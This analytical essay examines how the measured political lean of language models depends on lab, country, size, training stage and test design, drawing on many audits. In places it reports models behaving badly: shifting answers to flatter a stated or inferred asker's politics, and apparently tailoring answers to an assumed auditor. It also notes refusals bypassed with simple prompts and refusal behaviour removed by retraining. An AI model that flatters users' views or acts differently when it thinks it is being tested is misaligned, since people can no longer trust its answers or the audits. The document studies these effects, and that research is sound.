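Suppose two American labs score −9 and −5, and two Chinese labs score −1 and +3. The country averages are −7 and +1, and each lab is only 2 points from its own country's average, so most of the variation is between countries.

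Suppose the data also included a French lab at −10, the only one in France. French labs in general might average −10, or they might average −4 and this one might be unusually low. Both explanations would fit the data perfectly. As with a lab that has a single release, the software would divide the −10 between country and lab based on how much countries and labs vary elsewhere.

Real samples often include only one lab from a country, so the lab's effect can't be separated from the country's. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models from 17 organisations in eight countries, and five of those countries had only one organisation each.

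### Country and prompt language

Buyl and colleagues' study, published in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026, is the best-known evidence that a model's origin matters. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of six languages it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably its writer seemed to view the person. The first prompt is more like an ordinary request for information than a political questionnaire is.

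Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable. But the Arab group consisted of two models with 30 billion and 9 billion parameters, while every American model with a known or estimated size had at least 90 billion, so this comparison doesn't separate region from size. The study also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, which combines the effects of language and origin.

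The comparisons within countries isolate the effect of the lab better. Among American models answering in English, Google's was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to xAI's, and Meta's were closer to Google's. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to China and Russia. Country alone can't explain these differences. However, most labs had only one model in the study, so the gap between Google and xAI could be specific to those two releases.

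Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated language from origin more cleanly. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and asked four models for everyday writing help with each, such as a report outline or a letter to the user's boss. Each model answered the same 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. A Google model graded the responses on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The table, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of responses that favoured the issue minus the percentage that opposed it.

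| Model | Lab | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | Alibaba (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On Chinese issues, switching from English to Chinese made every model more favourable, by 17 points for Llama and by 35 to 42 for the others. On American issues, the same switch made the American models more favourable and the Chinese models less favourable. A single language effect for all labs would not fit this pattern, so the lab equation would need a separate one for each lab or country.

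In both languages, the Chinese models were also more favourable on Chinese issues, and less favourable on American ones, than both American models. This looks like a country effect, but labs in the same country differed too. On Chinese issues in Chinese, OpenAI's model was 24 points from Meta's and only 10 from DeepSeek's. A favourable answer on an American issue does not always favour the United States, since the list includes cooperation between China and Russia against it.

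The country pattern comes from only four labs, so it is less secure than it might seem from 36,000 prompts. Four labs can be divided into an American pair and a Chinese pair in six ways. If country made no difference, the real division would still have a one-in-six chance of producing the largest gap in the expected direction.

Lim and Röttger compared the influence of language and country of origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of responses differ and is zero when they are identical. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, so language mattered slightly more overall. Because they pooled the two labs in each country, the second figure cannot separate lab from country. They describe their findings about origin as purely descriptive because they could not separate origin from the labs' training data.

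Other studies also include only one French lab, so they cannot separate the lab's effect from the country's. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral rate six world leaders. DeepSeek's model rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. The model from Mistral, the French lab, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

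Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 24 political issues to nine models. Only DeepSeek's model took China's side on its treatment of minorities, human rights in Xinjiang and territorial claims in the South China Sea. They suggest that where a lab is based may influence its model's stances. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese lab in both studies, so the results could reflect either the country or the lab. Four of the eight other models in the second study came from OpenAI. That study also found that changing the prompt language shifted stances more effectively than rewording questions or supplying arguments, usually towards the side that speaks that language.

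Results from a single Chinese lab can be a misleading guide to Chinese labs as a group. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They measured each model's preference in log-odds, where zero is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. In English, Alibaba's chat model scored +2.91, Baichuan's +0.17, Zhipu's −0.10 and 01.AI's −0.72. The average is about +0.6, but without Alibaba it is −0.2. A study with only one Chinese lab could therefore have found that Chinese models strongly favour China or that they lean against it, depending on whether it chose Alibaba or 01.AI.

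The language effect may come from text that labs in every country use. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large open collection of Chinese web text for wording from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then trained an American model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, further on scripted news articles. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

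### Size and release date

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that size affects a model's political leaning. They gave a handful of open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice tool, in German and English. They used each model's agreement with the parties to calculate a hypothetical seat allocation in the Bundestag, then derived a left–right position from it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9 per cent left of centre, models with 32 billion 14 per cent, and the largest 22 per cent.

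Both of the largest models were Meta's, so the comparison between size classes is partly a comparison between labs. Comparing Meta's models with each other gives better evidence about size, because the lab is the same. In both the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, the larger model was further left. The Llama 3 models were about 3 points further left than the corresponding Llama 2 models. Translating the statements moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average, but not always in the same direction.

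*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, gives some support for the size effect. Rozado ranked 20 chat models from least to most left-leaning by combining political questionnaires with measures of the models' policy advice, vocabulary and comments on public figures. All 20 leaned left overall. Llama 2 ranked fourth at 7 billion parameters, ninth at 13 billion and eleventh at 70 billion. The larger Llama 3 and Google's larger Gemma model also ranked further left than the smaller versions. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked further left than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku ranked further left than the large Claude 3 Opus.

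Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that size did not significantly predict whether a model was centre-right, centre-left or left-leaning. They could test this only among open models, because most labs with closed models do not publish sizes. Region, release date and openness were not significant predictors either. They had asked 43 models American survey questions on elections, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. They scored answers from −1 for consistently Republican to +1 for consistently Democratic, and the 41 models with usable scores averaged 0.23.

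The analysis had no term for labs, even though Google had both the two most Republican models (the larger Gemma 2 versions, at −0.39 and −0.37) and the third most Democratic (Gemini 1.5 Pro, at +0.80). All five European models were Mistral's, so the estimate for Europe is an estimate for one lab. Sorting the scores into three categories also discards information, and a statistically nonsignificant result does not show that the effect is zero.

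Size could matter within labs and still not predict lean across them. Suppose two labs sell these models:

| | 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab P | −10 | −14 | |
| Lab Q | | −6 | −10 |
| Average | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each lab's larger model is 4 points further left than its smaller one, but the average is the same at every size because lab Q builds larger models and leans left less. The comparison of Meta's models corresponds to the rows for individual labs, and Peng and colleagues' analysis corresponds to the bottom row.

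The test can also create an apparent size effect. A small model that answers partly at random will score close to the centre on average, whatever its lean, while a larger one that answers more consistently will score further out. In their score, Peng and colleagues deliberately multiply the direction of a model's answers by how consistent they are. By contrast, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models examples of real people's survey answers before each question and found that larger models generally had smaller bias scores. Size therefore seems to matter sometimes within a model family, by an amount and perhaps in a direction that depends on the test.

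### Which stage of training carries the lean

If labs still differ after controlling for country, size, release date and language, the difference must have arisen somewhere in how they build their models. Rozado compared the 20 chat models with six base models. The base models leaned mildly left, but each leaned less to the left than any of the chat models.

That suggests most of the lean comes from post-training. But Rozado cautions that base models often produce incoherent text or ignore the question, which adds noise and pulls their scores towards the centre. Post-training could therefore be neutral and just make an existing lean easier to measure.

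Bladon and Bent reduced this problem by measuring the probabilities that a model assigned to the answers "A" and "B" instead of using its written responses. They tested a base model and a chat model from each of seven labs. Six of the base models were close to neutral on China, scoring between −0.73 and −0.15. Zhipu's was the exception, possibly because it had already had some post-training.

Post-training moved Alibaba's model towards China by 3.06 and the models of all three Western labs away from China by between 0.72 and 2.04. For six of the seven labs, the model shifted towards the developer's own side, China or the West. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight, so the pattern across labs is suggestive but weak. The change in Alibaba's model is much harder to attribute to chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base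 models may have preferences that their test did not detect.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, give more weight to pretraining. They classified samples of the training data for three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In OLMo's post-training data, the ratio was 4.5 to one at one stage and 6.3 to one at another, though a smaller share of the documents was political. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the pattern. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the stances.

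These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ceron and colleagues chose training collections that did not overlap, yet found very similar political stances in them. If every lab's web text leans the same way to a similar degree, pretraining will give all the models a similar lean, which the lab equation counts in its question baselines. Post-training could then produce most of the differences between labs. This explanation is a conjecture, partly because one study measured preferences between countries and the other measured positions on domestic policy.

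Post-training also has several stages, and a lab could add to a model's lean at any of them. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the measured bias in one OLMo 3 model rose from 36 to 46 to 52 per cent over three successive post-training stages. Haller and colleagues found that post-training could reverse a model's political bias.

### One set of weights, two organisations

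A lab normally does both the pretraining and the post-training of its models, so comparing labs cannot separate the effects of the two stages. But some labs publish their models' weights (the learned parameters), which other organisations can then train further. Two organisations' versions of the same model share their pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards.

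The American search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek's R1 and called the result R1-1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity's version showed none of R1's censorship patterns on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another group that edited R1's weights directly, after which the model answered politically sensitive questions without refusing. These cases show that R1's behaviour did not follow inevitably from its pretraining. They do not prove that DeepSeek's post-training introduced it, because later training can also override behaviour learned in pretraining. A model that stops refusing may also still favour either side of a contested question.

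In Rozado's ranking, Mistral's own chat version of Mixtral 8x7B ranked seventh, while Nous Research's version ranked eighteenth, among the most left-leaning. Mistral's 7B chat model ranked third, and Hugging Face's Zephyr, a retrained Mistral 7B, ranked fifth. So two organisations can turn much the same base model into assistants that lean quite differently or about the same, though ranks do not show how large the differences were.

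Shared weights can also undermine a comparison between labs. Exler and colleagues tested the effect of origin by comparing DeepSeek's R1 with an American model called S1. They found a difference of only 1.8 percentage points and concluded that origin was unlikely to matter. But according to the list of versions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the only R1 of the size they tested uses weights from Alibaba's Qwen. S1 is also a retrained Qwen model. They therefore compared two organisations' versions of Chinese models from the same family, which provides little evidence about differences between American and Chinese pretraining.

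A proper experiment would give several base models the same sets of post-training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes such an experiment on cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), in which instruction data was swapped between OLMo and T5 models. The resulting models had more similar biases when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. Political lean may behave differently, since raters and guidelines address it more directly, but the same design would work.

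DeepSeek has already made some of the models a political version would need, since it built versions of R1 from both Meta's Llama weights and Alibaba's Qwen. Comparing these two versions would vary the base while holding the post-training roughly constant. To vary the post-training on roughly the same base, an auditor could compare DeepSeek's Qwen version with Alibaba's own. Including such models would require separate terms in the lab equation for the organisation that did the pretraining and the one that did the post-training.

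### What a lab effect would mean

A lab effect, in the causal sense, is how much a release's lean would change if a different lab had made it and everything outside the labs' control stayed the same. National law is outside a lab's control, but the lab chooses a model's size. If a lab's models lean left because they are large, adjusting for size removes part of the lab effect.

Which variables to adjust for therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. An agency choosing between two chatbots doesn't need to adjust for any, because each product's lab, country, size and release date come together. Someone who wants to know whether a lab's guidelines cause its models' lean has to hold country, size and release date constant, and preferably the base model too.

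Even a clean causal estimate of a developer's effect would not show that anyone intended it. The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper suggests that models reflect their makers' views, but the researchers did not measure those views and say they did not aim to identify causes. One of them, Tijl De Bie, said the models' viewpoints matched what are "commonly perceived to be" their creators' views (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Such perceptions are a loose standard. Chang and colleagues found that xAI's Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very highly, which contradicted the stated opinion of xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

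Waight and colleagues think state media have so far influenced American models indirectly and unintentionally. Rozado suggests that the people who rate answers may follow prevailing cultural norms or guess at what their employer wants. Either process could produce a persistent lab effect without any instruction from the lab.

Some outputs suggest that a model is following a rule. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to rate Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. This is better evidence of a restriction than an average score, but it does not show whether DeepSeek chose the restriction or Chinese regulators required it. In the United States, xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software, which it called unauthorised, steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. The public learned the cause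 from xAI's account.

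## How the test changes the measured lean

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested the models behind several popular chatbots on political questions designed by researchers. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a reprint of the article, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on almost every question, while Google's Gemini mostly presented both sides. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that every model leaned left, including Elon Musk's Grok. A critic later reran the test on two of the models and showed how much the result depended on the test's conditions.

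### The same two models under four conditions

The Post's main measure was the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments. This share was 80 per cent (24 of 30) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43.3 per cent (13 of 30) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Post's system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The critic lifted the word limit, then removed the whole system prompt, and finally dropped questions that presented a fringe position. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One dropped question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

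| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80.0% | 43.3% | 37 |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45 |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% | 25 |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 16 |

GPT-5.5 gave more one-sided answers than Claude under all four conditions, but the gap between them ranged from 16 to 45 points. GPT-5.5 presented only the left's case four times in five under one condition and less than one time in six under another.

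A 30-word limit barely leaves room for one argument, so a model has to choose which side's case to include, and that choice reveals something about its lean. People who ask for a one-line answer may get the same result. But most users set no such limit, so the Post's figure is a poor guide to what they see. The system prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, which seemed to make the answers more one-sided too. The critic suspected that the word "essay" led the models to argue a case, though the differences in that comparison were within the margin of error.

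Dropping the fringe questions has a different kind of effect because it changes what the test covers. The replication's percentages are consistent with five answers to each of 30 questions, 19 of which remained after the cut. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 65 per cent of its answers to the 11 excluded questions and Claude did so in 25 per cent. That 40-point gap accounted for much of the difference between the two models. Excluding these questions makes sense if the aim is to measure lean on current disputes between the parties, but the filter depends on what each party's voters think in a given year.

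The definition of lean mattered as much as the prompt. The critic also had newer models rescore the answers to the 19 remaining questions by stricter criteria. When the graders counted any preference for the left's arguments, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 per cent of Claude's leaned left. When they counted the answer's overall position, the figures were 67.4 and 15.8 per cent. The gap between the models on those questions was 43 points by the first criterion and 52 by the second, compared with 16 when the grader counted missing arguments. An answer can present both sides and still recommend one of them, so a model can do well on missing arguments and badly on the other two measures.

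### What 30 questions can show

If the 30 questions were a random sample of all contested questions, the standard error of a share p would be √(p(1 − p)/30), which is about 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5's 80 per cent and 9 for Claude's 43.3 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals would be about 63 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 27 to 61 per cent for Claude.

The error in the gap is harder to calculate because both models answered the same questions, so it depends on how many questions both were one-sided on. If GPT-5.5 was one-sided on all 13 of the questions where Claude was, the standard error of the gap is 8.8 points and the interval runs from 19 to 54. If they were both one-sided on only seven questions, the fewest the totals allow, the standard error is 14.5 points and the interval runs from 8 to 65. In either case GPT-5.5 comes out as more one-sided under the Post's conditions, but the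 size of the gap is very uncertain even with the prompt unchanged.

The order of the models is less certain under the last condition. GPT-5.5's 15.8 per cent is 15 answers out of 95, which could have come from as few as three questions. If they did, and each question was as likely to produce such answers from one model as from the other, all three would produce them from the same model a quarter of the time.

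Sampling error matters much less when two versions of a prompt are compared on the same questions. GPT-5.5's share fell by 46 points when the system prompt was removed, so its answers to at least 14 of the 30 questions must have changed. That is far too many for an unlucky choice of questions to explain. The comparison still covers only one release from each lab, so it can rank GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.8 but not OpenAI against Anthropic.

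### Who the model takes the asker to be

A test's conditions include what the model infers about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel varied the information about the asker and kept the questions fixed. In April 2026 they gave six models from five labs three tests: 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, a shorter Pew quiz, and the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. All six models leaned left on all three tests.

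They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, this time opening with a sentence about the asker. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses. The table shows how often the models' answers to the 500 questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

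| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, all six models crossed to the Republican side. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o was the only model to stay left of centre on that test, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI made almost no difference.

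In the experiment's best-known result, models moved eight times as far to the right for a Republican asker as they moved to the left for a Democratic one. The shifts are measured by Wasserstein distance, as in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison with the public, rescaled so that 1 is the greatest possible distance. On average, the models' answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers for the Republican asker and 0.010 closer to Democrats' answers for the Democratic one. The direction of the asymmetry is fairly secure because all six models showed it. But the eightfold ratio means little because its denominator is so close to zero, and when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs of the experiment, the leftward shift was zero.

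The distance measure can also miss a move to the left. Suppose a question has four options ordered from left to right. Democrats split evenly between options 1 and 2, and Republicans between options 2 and 3. A model that picks option 2 is half a step from each party on average. If it moves one step left to option 1, it is still half a step from Democrats but one and a half from Republicans. This may be why the share of answers closer to Democrats rose by 10 to 17 points for the Democratic asker although the average distance from Democrats barely changed. The share fell by 28 to 62 points for the Republican asker, so the asymmetry measured by shares is much smaller than eightfold. The shares also had less room to rise than to fall.

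### Is the default lean real?

Törnberg and Schimmel think the ordinary audit prompt already suggests an asker who wants left-leaning answers. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model to say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. With no stated asker, the models named the answer typical of Democrats 75 per cent of the time and the one typical of Republicans 11 per cent. They named the Democratic answer 87 per cent of the time when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19 per cent when the asker was a conservative Republican. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

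On this reading, part of the left lean in audits comes from models adjusting their answers to suit an asker they assume is an academic. The rival view is that the models lean left by default and also adapt to people who state their politics. Both views predict a large shift when the asker identifies as a Republican, so observing that shift does not show which view is right.

The 75 per cent figure doesn't settle the question either. A model may regard the left-leaning answer as correct and assume that the asker wants the correct answer. Its expectation about the asker would then result from its lean rather than cause it. This explanation better fits the models' estimates of the asker's politics. They placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

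The most useful evidence comes from askers with no stated politics. If the default lean were mostly deference to a liberal academic, it should shrink a good deal when someone else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tested an "ordinary American", a retiree and a student doing civics homework. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American and the retiree moved the models away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. The student moved them slightly toward Democrats. The default lean therefore barely changes when the asker is an ordinary person.

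Two other arguments for their reading are weaker than they look. The first is that models that leaned further left by default also moved further right for the Republican, with a correlation of 0.80. But with only six models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 0.98. Some correlation would also arise anyway if a Republican asker pulled all the models to roughly the same place, since those that began further left would have to move further. The second argument is that the shift reflects sensitivity to an audience and not obedience to an instruction. But "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could easily pass for a request to answer like one. Better evidence for an audience effect comes from a version without this ambiguity, in which the asker works for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It produced the same pattern on a smaller scale.

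The left lean in standard audits therefore seems to accurately describe how these models answer someone whose politics they don't know, but it is a bad description of how they answer a declared conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel concede the first point, writing that their results do not make the default lean an artefact.

The models did not all shift equally, which matters more for comparing labs than the size of the shift. The table gives the distance between each model's answers and Democrats' answers on the 30 most partisan questions, so a lower number means the two are closer.

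| Model | No stated asker | Ordinary American | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.172 | 0.315 | 0.816 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.216 | 0.225 | 0.748 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.258 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.297 | 0.272 | 0.804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.653 |

GPT-5 was the closest of the six models to Democrats when no asker was stated and the furthest from them when the asker was a conservative Republican. Even with the "ordinary American" asking, it was only fifth closest. Thirty questions are too few to trust every change in the ranking, but the shifts were also unequal on the full set of 500 questions. OpenAI's two models were near opposite ends of the range on that set, with a shift of 0.086 for GPT-4o and 0.228 for GPT-5. The lab equation may need a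 test effect for each release, because a single effect per lab would average these two shifts together.

Few people state their party when they ask a question, but a chatbot with memory may pick it up from earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts just before the November midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small fraction of a point on that scale.

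That preliminary result suggests that chatbots shift their answers much less when they infer a user's politics from ordinary use than when the user states them explicitly. However, the two experiments used different questions and scales, and asking where a Senate candidate stands leaves less room for opinion than asking whether abortion should be legal. If a chatbot shifts its answers left for Democrats and right for Republicans by equal amounts, and the two groups use it equally, an audit from a blank account may still give about the right average.

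### The questionnaire's own lean

A questionnaire can shift every model's score in the same direction. In the Political Compass Test, agreement is the right-leaning response to 36 statements and the left-leaning response to 20, by Törnberg and Schimmel's count. A model that mildly agreed with every statement would score about +0.26 on their scale, slightly to the right. Because language models often tend to agree, left-leaning scores on the test are more convincing.

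A model can also score near the test's centre without being moderate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website to find out how it calculates its scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, and 43 affect the social one. Based on their figures, a model that answered at random would average zero over many runs, but a single run would typically land about two points from the centre on the economic axis, which spans −10 to +10. One run could therefore give a model with no views a visible lean.

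Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models from Google and Alibaba, each under 300 combinations of conditions. Most of the models averaged left of centre and towards the libertarian end of the social axis, but scores changed markedly with the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. The smallest models scored near the centre, but they warn against reading this as moderation, because inconsistent answers also produce a score near the centre. A lab that sells mostly small models could therefore look more centrist than a competitor.

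### The API and the app

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in that year's American elections. The prompt was "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate", followed by an instruction not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), picked the Republican in 92 per cent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

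Convovo queried both models through their APIs, with web search on. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which it said is designed to be objective by default. Its claim about the app is well supported. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

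The result still matters despite this objection, because other companies build products on the API whose users get the model without ChatGPT's instructions. The app may also still have a lean on subtler questions, such as which issues matter most in a race, even if it refuses to name a candidate. Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations that largely matched the API's. This is some evidence that the refusals hide the preference without removing it, although a prompt written to defeat a refusal is an unusual test condition.

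The API does not give access to the bare model either. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. Nobody outside xAI knows what that text contains or can tell how much of Grok's 92 per cent comes from it rather than from the model.

Allowing web search can also change the measured lean. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. But a model's choice of sources also depends on the questions it is asked. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models read to answer voters' questions about Senate races and found that Grok read the New York Times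 a great deal.

Grok's lean has reversed between tests. It leaned left in the Post's test, and Americans who rated models' answers in 2025 considered it the most left-wing, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. In Convovo's test it was overwhelmingly Republican. The company may have changed the model between releases, asking it to pick a candidate may produce a different lean than asking about policy, or the search results and hidden text may account for the difference. Because the tests differ in all these respects, they cannot show which explanation is right. Finding out would require putting one release of Grok through both kinds of test, with search on and off.

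### Refusals as missing answers

The 92 and 97 per cent figures leave out refusals. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) turns the first of them into a share of races, but it is a share of the answers that named a Republican or a Democrat. A refusal is a missing answer, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much difference missing answers could make. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions and a fraction s of those answers lean left, then the share of all questions on which it would lean left lies between

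a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing answers would have leaned left, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions and 70 per cent of those answers lean left, the true share is between 42 and 82 per cent, so the model could be on either side of an even split. The width of that range equals the refusal rate, 40 points, so asking ten times as many questions would not narrow it.

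Comparisons between models are less reliable when the models refuse at different rates. Suppose one lab's model answers 60 per cent of the questions and leans left on 70 per cent of those, while a competitor's answers 90 per cent and leans left on 60 per cent of those. Judged only by its answers, the first model leans left 10 points more often. If both had answered every question, the first could have leaned left on 42 to 82 per cent of them and the competitor's on 54 to 64 per cent. The first model could therefore lean left anywhere from 28 points more often to 22 points less often than the competitor's.

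The limits are not always this wide, and Convovo's main result holds despite them. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) took the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* from the study's public data. Each model gave 1,437 answers, three for each of 479 races.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Picked another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
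| Possible share for Democrats, all answers | 75–97% | 6–32% |

Even if every GPT refusal were counted as a choice against the Democrat, and every Grok refusal as a choice for the Democrat, the two models would still be 43 points apart. Refusals therefore do not account for the difference between them under this prompt.

In a follow-up requested by TechCrunch, Parikh turned off web search and gave both models the candidates' names in 30 races. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and refused five times. Grok picked three Democrats and refused 27 times. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's Republican lean disappeared, and Parikh concluded that Grok's lean comes from its searches while GPT's is "in the weights". The evidence for GPT is good, since its share for Democrats would be between 80 and 97 per cent however it chose in the races it refused. Grok's share could be anything from 10 to 100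 per cent, so its lean may have vanished or may be hidden by its refusals.

A larger version of the test leaves the question open. With search off and the candidates listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races and GPT in 43, according to 林. It is also unclear which change caused the refusals, because the test changed the search setting and supplied names and parties at the same time.

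Tighter limits require an assumption. If an auditor assumes that between half and 90 per cent of the missing answers in the first example would have leaned left, the range shrinks from 42–82 per cent to 62–78 per cent. Stating such an assumption openly is better than dropping the refusals, because dropping them assumes that the missing answers would have split exactly as the others did. There may also be no underlying answer behind a refusal. Users receive only the refusal, so an audit of what users receive should report refusals as a separate outcome. The limits are for audits that treat lean as a tendency the model would show if it answered.

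### Graders as polling firms

Free-text answers need a grader, which is now usually another language model. Graders differ in what they score as slanted, so each adds a house effect of its own. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a blog post from the software-testing company Promptfoo, reports a test in which four models answered political questions and scored one another. GPT-4.1 was the furthest left both in its answers and in its judgement of the other models. Those models are now old, and a company blog is not a strong source, but the finding illustrates how the same lean could enter an audit twice, once through the answers and once through the grading.

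Safety testing provides better measurements of how much graders matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used three models to judge whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average rating. The total rose to 73 per cent after including graders' disagreements about particular responses and their different reactions to the grading instructions. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than half a per cent. Across applications in safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so accurate margins of error would be two to three times as wide.

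It therefore makes sense to spend money on more graders before more repeats. In the safety data, using three graders and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one of each. Adding many more repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent, at more than ten times the cost. Political slant is at least as subjective as safety, so similar figures would not be surprising, though the shares will differ between audits.

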